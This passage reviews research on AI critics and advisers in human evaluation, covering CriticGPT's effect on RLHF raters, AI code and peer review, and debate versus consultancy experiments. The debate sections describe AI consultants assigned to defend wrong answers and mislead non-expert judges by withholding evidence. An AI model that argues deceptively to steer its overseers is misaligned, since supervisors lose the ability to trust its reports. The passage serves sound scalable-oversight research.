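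The researchers interpret this as evidence that the critic found real errors. Raters work quickly and miss things, and someone told where to look may confirm a missed error in a minute. The 24% would then be the share of flagged answers that had brought mistakes into the training data.

The result could also mean that a list of alleged flaws makes people grade more harshly. A contractor who reads that an answer omits an important exception may come to regard the exception as important, even though nobody would otherwise have noticed its absence. Every answer started with the highest mark, so a second look could lower the rating but not raise it, and the critique gave the contractor a reason to lower it.

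The two percentages also come from different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic was at all accurate, the flagged answers were worse on average. Suppose it flagged a quarter of the flawless-rated answers, including every one that an unaided second rater would have marked down. An unaided rater would then have marked down 24% of the flagged answers, and showing the critique would have made no difference. If it instead flagged half of the flawless-rated answers, the unaided rate would be 12%, and the critique could explain only the other 12 points.

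An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly assigning one set of flagged answers to three groups of raters. The first group would see no critique, the second would see the critic's own critique, and the third would see a convincing critique of a problem known not to exist. The table shows the results expected if each explanation were the only true one, using 6% as the rate for uninfluenced raters.

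| Explanation | No critique | Critic's critique | False critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic selected worse answers | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| The critic pointed out real flaws that raters had missed | 6% | 24% | 6% |
| Any alleged flaw lowers the rating | 6% | 24% | 24% |

Real results would probably be a mixture. If the three rates were 12%, 24% and 16%, selection would account for 6 of the 18 points between 6% and 24%, and false critiques alone would raise the rate by 4 points. Experts who hadn't seen any critique would still have to examine the answers and decide which of the lower ratings were correct.

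Some of the evidence limits how strongly the critiques could have swayed contractors. In 76% of the flagged cases, the contractor did not report a problem that substantially lowered the rating, so contractors were willing to dismiss the critic or treat its complaint as minor. McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors confirmed problems more often, and reported fewer invented ones, when the researchers selected critiques that the reward model scored highly. This is consistent with contractors responding to good evidence. But the reward model had learned what contractors like in a critique, so high-scoring critiques may also simply be more persuasive.

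### The effect of a one-way push on training

A critic lowers ratings because its output consists of complaints, which give a rater reasons to lower a mark but hardly any reason to raise one. Training strengthened this tendency in CriticGPT, since the large majority of its examples contained a planted bug and finding it was usually the right thing to do. In most of the experiments, the researchers also used a search procedure that made the critic repeatedly quote a part of the code and comment on it. The procedure chose among 28 candidates using the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage quoted. At the usual setting, a critique quoted four passages on average.

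Critiques that lowered every rating equally would do little harm to RLHF. The reward model learns from differences between answers, so if every rating fell by 0.7 points, the ranking would stay the same. But the effect is unlikely to be uniform, because a critic will flag some features more than others.

In one of the paper's examples, the task was to write a function that opens files only in a safe folder. CriticGPT correctly flagged that the program checked only the beginning of the file's path, so a folder with a similar name could pass. It also flagged the program for opening files only for reading and for printing error messages. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated how serious these other issues were. If raters regularly lowered marks for such issues, the model in training would learn to avoid them, whether or not users cared.

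A mistake that the critic encourages every rater to make is a bigger problem than random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many ratings. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but concede in their discussion of limitations that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance". They did not test the assumption because they would have had to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, which they considered too expensive.

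Having reviewers compare two answers to the same question should reduce the problem, because a critic that finds fault with both gives them no overall reason to prefer either. Both teams at OpenAI tested whether critiques improved reviewers' verdicts in such comparisons, and neither found a clear benefit.

Saunders's team asked labellers to choose the better of two answers and used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the gold label. Critiques written by people made a single labeller significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance. McAleese's team gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the automated tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them choose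 the correct solution.

These null results don't rule out a benefit from better critics. McAleese and colleagues used an early version of their critic for this test and suspect it was too weak. They had sampled many solutions to get pairs that people found difficult, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. Still, the evidence that critiques help reviewers find more flaws is much stronger than the evidence that they help reviewers make better choices.

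### Professional developers and automated reviews

Researchers outside OpenAI have since studied critiques in ordinary code review, in which a developer examines a colleague's program before it goes into use. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 people, 28 of them working developers, with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience. The participants completed 72 reviews of short programs in which the researchers had planted problems.

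Each participant reviewed different programs under different conditions. Participants worked alone in one condition and started from a review by ChatGPT in another. In the third, they started from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants that it was generated automatically.

Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They reported a larger number of minor problems than developers who worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones. They also concentrated on the parts of the program mentioned in the automated review, while the parts that people commented on when working alone varied widely. The automated reviews did not make developers faster or more confident. Even the perfect review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check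 it against the code.

That last finding makes it unlikely that they accepted comments without reading them. Their narrower attention may be the more serious effect, because it could cause errors of omission, as missing marks did in the mammogram experiment by Taib and colleagues. It also makes a second reviewer less useful. Two people who each independently find half of the bugs will find 75% together, but if both search only the places flagged by the same critic, they may find little more than one of them would alone.

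A reviewer who stays close to an AI critic's list can miss problems that the list leaves out. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT to review 179 proposed changes to real software that people had already reviewed. It raised only 10% of the points the human reviewers had made. It also raised many others, and the researchers considered about 40% of these meaningful.

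If that 40% applied to the reviews in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who kept 89 of every 100 comments would have kept at least 49 that did not matter. The programs differed, so this is only a rough indication. Tufano and colleagues also did not give anyone deliberately wrong comments, so the 89% does not show how many wrong comments an experienced developer would accept.

Developers may still prefer to start with an AI's critique, even though they then see an opinion before forming their own. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

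### Critics that can stay silent

OpenAI's later code reviewer reports fewer problems by design. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They judge a comment by its expected value:

value = chance it is correct × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

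Suppose a real bug takes an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth showing only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. A critic that lists every conceivable flaw can therefore do more harm than good, even if some of its comments are valuable.

Trębacz and colleagues apply a different standard to automated checks during training, where they want to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept that the checks will be over-sensitive. They warn that a model that learns to satisfy such checks may become overly cautious. A consistent bias in human ratings could have the same kind of effect.

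At OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This is better evidence of the reviewer's influence than of its accuracy, because a developer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or reject a correct comment. The paper also reports fewer cases in which approved code later needed a bug fix. That is closer to evidence of benefit, but other changes at the company could have contributed.

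An AI reviewer that often leaves no comments can influence developers in both directions. Its comments make them more critical of a program, while a review without comments may reassure them. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

Another way to counter a one-sided critic is to critique its critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports success with this approach in experiments with people, and suggests that judging which of two critiques is better may be easier than judging the original answer. A second critic could expose an invented bug, but it could also persuade a rater to dismiss a real one. A fair test would therefore have to include both real and invented bugs.

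A shared critique may also make reviewers' ratings more alike. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages were similar, at 5.25 and 5.75, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings was one point with the shared critique and five points among the conference's reviewers. The study raises anchoring as a possible explanation, though four ratings are far too few to establish it. If anchoring did occur, the closer agreement could lead an editor to mistake four responses to one critique for four independent opinions.

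## Conference peer reviewers given AI feedback

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, where other experts in the field review and score each paper. A more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. The decision affects the authors' careers. A large conference collects tens of thousands of reviews, enough to detect effects too small to detect in an experiment with 30 pathologists.

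Nobody knows for certain which papers deserve acceptance, so researchers can see whether reviewers' scores moved with an AI's output but usually can't tell whether the scores became more accurate.

### AI comments on finished reviews

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a randomized experiment at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Before reviewing began, they randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half, or all of the reviews would receive AI comments. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

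The comments appeared about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. Only that reviewer and the conference's organizers could see them. Reviewers knew that a language model had written the comments and were free to ignore them.

The feedback system made five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two drafted comments separately, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed errors and nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the result. The comments asked reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages in the paper that might answer their questions, or asked them to rephrase unprofessional remarks. Most were about vagueness, because the system could suggest that a reviewer had overlooked something only if it could quote the relevant passage exactly. The researchers did not show the system the reviewers' scores and told it not to comment on remarks about ratings.

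| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received comments |
| Average change in length | +7 words | +21 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who changed a score after authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The first row slightly exaggerates the effect because it leaves out 3,521 reviews in the feedback group that received no comments, mostly those in which the system found nothing to improve. Even if no one revised those reviews, the revision rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, still 13 points above the control group, so the comments clearly caused many revisions.

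Revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. However, Thakkar's team chose these cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments, so the result reflects the comments' effect when reviewers used them well.

Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received AI comments left their reviews unchanged, and reviewers adopted only about 18% of all comments. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept most of ChatGPT's comments. Those developers started from ChatGPT's review and had to delete what they did not want, while the ICLR reviewers had to reopen reviews they had already finished. This may explain more of the difference than expertise or stakes do.

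### A change in wording without a change in verdict

The AI comments did not significantly change average scores before or after the authors replied. This is unsurprising, because the system gave reviewers no opinion of the paper. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the goal as better discussion between authors and reviewers, not advocacy for or against the paper. The stable scores are therefore weak evidence about what reviewers would do if an AI told them a paper was good or bad.

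In one published example, a reviewer accepted a correction from the AI but kept the criticism. The reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

In another example, a reviewer had complained that a paper tested too few visual tasks. The AI suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The criticism was the reviewer's own, but the authors had to answer questions a language model had written. Comparing scores cannot detect this mild form of steering.

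The comments could still have affected verdicts indirectly. Because they dealt only with weaknesses and questions, they might have strengthened the case against a paper, much as AI critiques lowered the ratings of summaries. They might also have helped authors, who can answer a specific objection more easily than a vague one. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviews in the feedback group.

Thakkar and colleagues conclude that the feedback did not substantially change acceptance rates. The 1.5-point difference was not statistically significant. But with about 3,850 papers in the control group and twice as many in the other, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3 points, so the experiment cannot rule out a 3-point increase, which would matter to authors.

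Reviewers who revised their reviews after receiving AI feedback were more likely than those who did not to lower their score for soundness and raise their confidence. They also raised their other scores more after the authors replied. These comparisons don't show that revising caused the changes, because reviewers chose whether to revise. Those who submitted early revised more often, and they may have been more conscientious from the start.

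### Reviews written with AI help

Many reviewers use a language model without the conference inviting them to. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such reviews give higher scores. The researchers analysed all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 with GPTZero, a commercial tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. GPTZero flagged 1.7% of reviews from the years before ChatGPT, and the researchers treated these as false alarms. After subtracting that rate, they estimated that reviewers had written at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews with AI help.

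AI-assisted reviews scored papers an average of 0.14 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19) on a scale from 1 to 10 than human reviews of the same papers. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To test whether this affected acceptance, Latona's team paired papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers that had none. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews, and the second paper's scores had to include all the human scores of the first. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be paired with a paper whose human reviewers gave it 6, 5 and 7. If several papers qualified, the researchers chose the one whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content.

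Papers with an AI-assisted review were accepted 3.1 percentage points more often than matched papers without one. For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, and 73.6% of those without an AI-assisted review were accepted.

The effect on acceptance seems large for a small difference in scores. Papers had about four reviews each, so an extra 0.14 points on one review raises the average by less than 0.04. In the matched sample, the acceptance rate rose from about 26% for papers whose shared scores averaged 4 to 5 to about 74% for those averaging 5 to 6. At that rate, a score increase of 0.04 would raise the acceptance rate by about 2 percentage points. The estimate of 4.9 percentage points is uncertain enough to include 2, but some of it may come from other differences between the papers.

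### Why AI may not have caused the higher scores

Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use a language model may be busier or less familiar with the topic, and may give safer, more generous scores with or without it. When another human reviewer had given a paper the lowest possible score, AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.45 points higher than the remaining human reviews did, a pattern that hurried reviewers who pick scores near the middle would also produce.

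The matched papers could also differ from each other. Only 19.6% of matched pairs shared a keyword, compared with 1.0% of randomly paired papers. Latona and colleagues calculated that the result for borderline papers could lose statistical significance if a hidden difference changed the odds of which paper in a pair received the AI-assisted review from 50:50 to a little beyond 52:48. Many ordinary differences between papers could have an effect that large.

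GPTZero cannot show how a reviewer used AI. It may put someone who wrote a review and had a model correct the English in the same category as someone who had the model write it all. Latona's team acknowledge that only the second use may affect scores.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found a similar pattern with a different detection method, based on word frequencies. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, and after accounting for quality, the researchers concluded that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, rather than favouring AI-written text.

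Sharma and colleagues also had language models write entire reviews. The models' ratings fell in such a narrow range that they barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than the models, so they cannot all have been copying a model's verdict.

The area chairs' decisions also suggest that they did not simply adopt a model's recommendations. When reviewers' scores were equal, area chairs whose reports showed signs of AI help recommended acceptance more often than other area chairs, whereas reports written entirely by a model tended to be harsher. This inference assumes that the researchers' prompts produced recommendations like those the area chairs saw.

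### An experiment on the rules for using AI

Randomly deciding which reviewers may use AI prevents systematic differences between those who may and those who may not. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some of the reviewers and papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

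The policies made almost no difference to verdicts. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

This result is more informative the more the two groups differed in their use of AI. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 respondents, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a language model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. If those figures are roughly right, the experiment is good evidence that the permitted kinds of help have little effect on scores.

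The ICML result is much weaker evidence about the effect of asking a model for its verdict, which both policies prohibited. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted to at least one prohibited use. An AI detector classified 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy, a difference of only 15 percentage points. If having a model write a review raised its score by 0.1 points, a 15-percentage-point difference in how often reviewers did this would change the average score by only 0.015 points. The result is therefore compatible with the small increase that Latona's team found.

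Laboratory experimenters can usually control who sees an assistant's output, but reviewers at work can open a chatbot whenever they like. Survey respondents often attributed prohibited use to their workload or to uncertainty about what was allowed. A rule that limits an assistant to supplying information may therefore not keep reviewers from seeing its opinions.

### A full AI review for every paper

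The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further at its 2026 conference by giving reviewers an AI's assessment of each paper. It did not let the AI give numerical ratings, and it kept all the human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. GPT-5 examined each of 22,977 papers in stages, criticized its own draft review and produced a list of strengths and weaknesses. The conference labelled the result as an AI review and added it to at least two human reviews. Reviewers and area chairs could use it in their discussions and final decisions.

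Biswas and colleagues ran a voluntary survey in which 13.8% of the responding reviewers and area chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. They did not measure whether scores moved towards the AI review, and they had no control group because every paper in the full review process received an AI review.

Influence on a small share of reviewers can still move the average score. If 13.8% of reviewers raised their scores by one point and the rest kept theirs the same, the average would rise by 0.14 points, the same as the difference in *The AI Review Lottery*. Reviewers may also not notice being influenced, and those who answered may not be typical. Area chairs, who recommend the decisions, submitted only 12 responses about AI reviews.

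Some movement towards the AI review would probably have been an improvement. When the researchers inserted errors into published papers, the system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Survey respondents also rated the AI reviews higher than human ones for finding technical errors.

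Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasizing minor issues and making technical errors. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. A reviewer might therefore reach a better verdict by following the AI on a faulty proof, but a worse one by following its judgment of which weaknesses matter.

A conference could measure the influence of AI reviews by generating two for each paper, one more favourable than the other, and randomly choosing which one reviewers see before they score the paper. With about 11,000 papers in each group and scores that vary as much as ICLR's, the conference could detect an average shift in scores of less than a tenth of a point.

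## Judges hearing one persuasive adviser or two opposed ones

Peer review has no gold labels, so conference organizers cannot tell when an AI review has misled a reviewer. Researchers who study debate between AI systems know when the advice is wrong because they use questions with known answers and decide in advance which answer each adviser will defend. In these studies, the judge is the person who hears the arguments and picks an answer.

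These researchers want to prepare for AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge and training both to win. They expected this to reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Experimenters imitate the knowledge gap by letting the advisers read a text that the judge cannot see. The judges are therefore deliberately non-experts and, unlike a pathologist with a slide, cannot check most of what an adviser claims.

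### Stories the judge has not read

Most of this evidence comes from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions that Pang and colleagues published in 2022 and that Wen and colleagues later used to study models trained on human approval. The experiments use its science-fiction stories, which average about 28,000 characters. Because the stories are obscure and made up, general knowledge is of little use. The experimenters choose questions that most people answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but correctly with unlimited time. The judge sees two possible answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

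In a consultancy, one adviser argues for one of the two answers, while in a debate two advisers argue for opposing answers. Advisers can quote selectively from the story, but they cannot pass off an invented passage as genuine because software marks the quotations that match the text.

The consultant is randomly assigned to defend the wrong answer in about half of the sessions, so its recommendation alone is no evidence for an answer and deserves no weight. The difference in judges' accuracy between sessions with a correct consultant and those with a wrong one shows how much the consultant's assignment determined their verdicts. Even careful judges can be steered this way, because they can weigh only the evidence that the consultant reveals.

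### Human and AI advisers

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team and six members of the research team. They took turns as judges and advisers in 413 sessions. GPT-4 replaced the human advisers in some sessions, but the judge was always a person. Judges could question the advisers and decided when to end the session.

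| Advisers | Consultant correct | Consultant wrong | All consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 88% | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% | 78% |

Each percentage is the share of sessions in which the judge chose the correct answer. The 88% is calculated by assuming that human consultants were wrong in exactly half of their sessions.

Human consultants steered the judges strongly. Accuracy was about 28 percentage points lower when the consultant defended the wrong answer, a difference too large to put down to chance. The judges were still right 60% of the time with these misleading consultants. They would have been right about half the time by guessing, since they started with almost no idea of the answer, giving each option a probability of 45% to 55% in 91% of debates. These judges therefore did not over-rely on wrong consultants.

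With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was bad at lying, and that judges who caught it in a lie could tell which answer was correct, whereas they still had some doubt when it was honest. There were only 76 of these sessions, so the reversal could also be due to chance.

Judges were significantly more accurate with debate between people than with consultancy (p = 0.04), but the comparison favours debate because the consultant was wrong half the time, as Michael's team acknowledge. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable human consultant, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy once the consultant was right about 86% of the time. Debate is therefore most valuable when an adviser's reliability is low or unknown.

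Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger experiment with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, as the only adviser. They trained 30 paid annotators and kept 21 as judges, chosen for how well they explained their answers and how often they agreed with each other. The researchers did not select for accuracy, because a real supervisor of a more knowledgeable AI would have no known correct answers to check against.

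In 953 judgments on 47 questions, these judges were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 88% after a debate. On a separate set of questions, judges with no adviser were right 60% of the time. Consultant and debate transcripts had the same word limit, so judges were not more accurate after debates because they had more to read. In two of the four formats, judges could comment between rounds, but this did not make them more accurate.

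Khan's team also read the transcript of every mistaken judgment. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges made mistakes in 22% of all consultancies, and about half of the consultants were wrong, so judges with a wrong consultant chose the wrong answer at least a third of the time. This is similar to the 40% for Michael's human consultants.

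An organization could combine the answers of several judges. Weighting each judge's answer by confidence raised accuracy after debates from 88% to as much as 98% with six judges. However, each judge had read a separately generated transcript, so the improvement may have come from averaging out the debaters' bad arguments as well as the judges' mistakes. Accuracy might improve much less if all six judges read the same transcript.

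### Confidence in mistaken answers

A supervisor can tolerate judges' mistakes more easily if the judges are unsure when they make them. Michael's judges stated a probability for each answer and scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct one, minus 0.05 for each further round. A judge who answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who answers 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

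With human consultants, judges chose the correct answer 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% without listening to the consultant. The deduction for extra rounds accounts for about 0.2 of this. Before that deduction, they averaged roughly −1.04. They would have averaged −0.83 if they had always answered 74% for the option they favoured, and overconfidence explains the difference. In debates between people, judges averaged −0.89, the only condition in which they did better than −1.

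Debate did not remove overconfidence among the most confident judges. After debates between people, those who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time.

The judges in Khan's experiment tended to be underconfident after debates, but their stated confidence was a better guide to accuracy than it was after consultancies. In debates where they could not comment, 65% of their answers had a confidence of at least 75%, and 94% of those answers were correct. About four in every 100 answers were therefore confident mistakes, and these made up a third of all mistakes.

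### Making the advisers more persuasive

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. The judges in these tests were language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo.

To make an adviser more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. Another model, which had no access to the story, estimated how likely each version was to persuade a judge, and the adviser used the highest-rated version. Some advisers also revised their arguments in response to criticism. Like RLHF, this process favors arguments that win approval and needs no gold labels.

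A judge's accuracy in consultancy is the average of how often the judge accepts correct consultants' answers and how often the judge rejects wrong ones. A judge who accepts 80% of correct consultants' answers and 40% of wrong consultants' answers is 70% accurate. If more persuasive arguments raise these figures to 85% and 65%, accuracy falls to 60%. If consultants always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50%. Khan's team suggest that wrong consultants had more room to improve because RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones.

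When debaters become more persuasive, both sides improve, so the judge's accuracy depends on the difference between them. Khan and colleagues measured this difference with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%. Debaters earned higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those who were more persuasive overall.

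Model judges may be a poor substitute for people here. With a consultant, they answered 54% of questions correctly, while people answered 78% of the same questions correctly. A judge barely better than chance is presumably much easier to steer. Khan's team also found that model judges favoured long arguments and sometimes accepted quotations that the software had not verified. The same model usually selected and judged the arguments, so the selection could have exploited that model's biases. When the researchers used a different model to select arguments, the link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy was weaker.

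In their one direct check with human judges, the researchers collected 519 judgments using two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. When these models were consultants, judges' accuracy depended less on whether the advice was correct than it did with GPT-4-Turbo, which suggests that more persuasive consultants do steer people more. Human judges were also less accurate after debates between the weaker models.

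However, the two weaker models produced very similar results, even though their Elo ratings were 139 points apart and the better one was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. What persuades a model judge may therefore differ from what persuades a person. The three models also differ in many ways besides persuasiveness, including how well they find relevant passages.

Earlier trials by the same team come closer to testing the selection process. The first trial used GPT-4 with no selection of arguments, while the main experiment used the best of 16 versions. In all of the trials and the main experiment, human judges' accuracy after debates without comments was between 86% and 92%. There is therefore little sign that selecting arguments for persuasiveness made human judges more accurate, although the questions and models varied between trials, which could have hidden a modest improvement.

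Michael's results follow the same pattern as those with model judges. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled human advisers lowered judges' accuracy in consultancies from 80% to 74% and raised it in debates from 78% to 84%. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance. For human judges, the claim that persuasive consultants do harm has more support than the claim that optimizing debaters helps.

### What an opponent adds

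Suppose a consultant claims that a character left his ship out of fear, and quotes a line about his shaking hands. The next line explains that he had a fever. A judge who has not read the story does not know to ask about illness, but an opponent can quote the next line. Expecting such a reply may also deter the consultant from making the false claim.

The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In Michael's experiment, 52% of mistakes in consultancies with human consultants involved a dishonest consultant who kept key evidence from the judge. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence, which contributed to 46% of mistakes. In Khan's debates, the figure was 67%. Both teams take this as a sign that better debaters would make judges more accurate. But better debaters would also defend wrong answers better, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge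 that their dishonest debaters may have missed effective strategies.

Khan's team tested the role of quotations, again with a model judge. The judge was least accurate when advisers could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Being able to argue apparently helped the advisers who were defending wrong answers. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

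Genuine quotations are not enough on their own, however. Michael's human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the debaters did, but their judges were less accurate. Quotes selected by an AI did not seem to mislead Jain's fact-checking raters, but that AI, unlike a dishonest consultant, was not trying to mislead them.

The explanation also depends on a short passage being enough to settle the question. A short passage can be enough in reading comprehension, but the evidence in a dispute about a medical treatment may be spread across many experiments with conflicting results. Khan and colleagues point out that without trusted quotations, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story that the judge could not disprove.

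The side defending the wrong answer may also have been unusually weak in these experiments. Models trained with RLHF to be honest often concede when defending a wrong answer, which makes the judge's choice easy. Khan's team rewrote their instructions repeatedly to prevent this and chose QuALITY partly because its wrong answers are easy to defend. They note that debate might not work with models inclined to deceive.

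Two earlier experiments with human judges found no benefit from hearing both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who had read a long text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not help people who had not read the full text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still performed about the same with or without the arguments.

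It is unclear why the later experiments succeeded. More interaction is an unlikely reason, since Khan's judges did just as well when they could only read a finished transcript. But those judges had completed a week of practice with feedback and another week of selection, and Michael's judges were mostly experienced debaters. An untrained reader may have no good way to choose between two plausible arguments, so the null results are a reason to doubt that debate would help people who have not learned to judge one.

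### Judges who already hold an opinion

QuALITY judges start without an opinion, but people who check claims about politics or health usually have one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, so these judges were not experts either. The gold labels came from a dataset in which experts had checked the claims against scientific articles.

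Each judge gave a first answer, spent three rounds with GPT-4o advisers, and answered again. There were 448 consultancies, each with one adviser, and 448 debates, each with two opposed advisers. The table divides the consultancies by whether the adviser was correct and whether the judge's first answer was correct.

| Consultant's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge correct at the end |
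|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 135 | 89.6% |
| Correct | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Correct | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges who started with the correct answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued against it. With the rows combined, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 83.9% with correct consultants and fell from 60.9% to 37.4% with wrong ones. The 22-point gain and 23.5-point loss nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy in consultancies fell only from 61.4% to 60.0%. Gains and losses had also nearly cancelled out for Jain's raters who saw reasoned verdicts.

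Unlike Michael's judges, these judges clearly over-relied on wrong consultants. They started with some knowledge, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy, whereas it can hardly do so for people who start by guessing. They still distinguished somewhat between good and bad advice. They switched to a correct consultant's answer in 75% of the cases where they had been wrong, and to a wrong consultant's answer in 51% of the cases where they had been right.

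Some of those harmful switches would probably have happened anyway. When the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer, the judge still changed to the opposite answer in 31 of 225 sessions (about 14%), evidently for reasons other than following the consultant. No group answered twice without an adviser to measure this background rate directly, but a rate of 14% cannot explain a reversal rate of 51%.

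Confidence in a correct first answer only partly protected judges from switching to a wrong one. Judges who had been right and more than 70% confident still ended up wrong in 26.7% of consultancies, counting those with correct and wrong consultants together, compared with 13.1% of debates.

Debates raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, about 10 points higher than after consultancies. The gain from their starting point was much smaller than that of the QuALITY judges. Rahman and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. As in Michael's experiment, judges' stated confidence after hearing a single adviser was less useful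 than always answering 50%.

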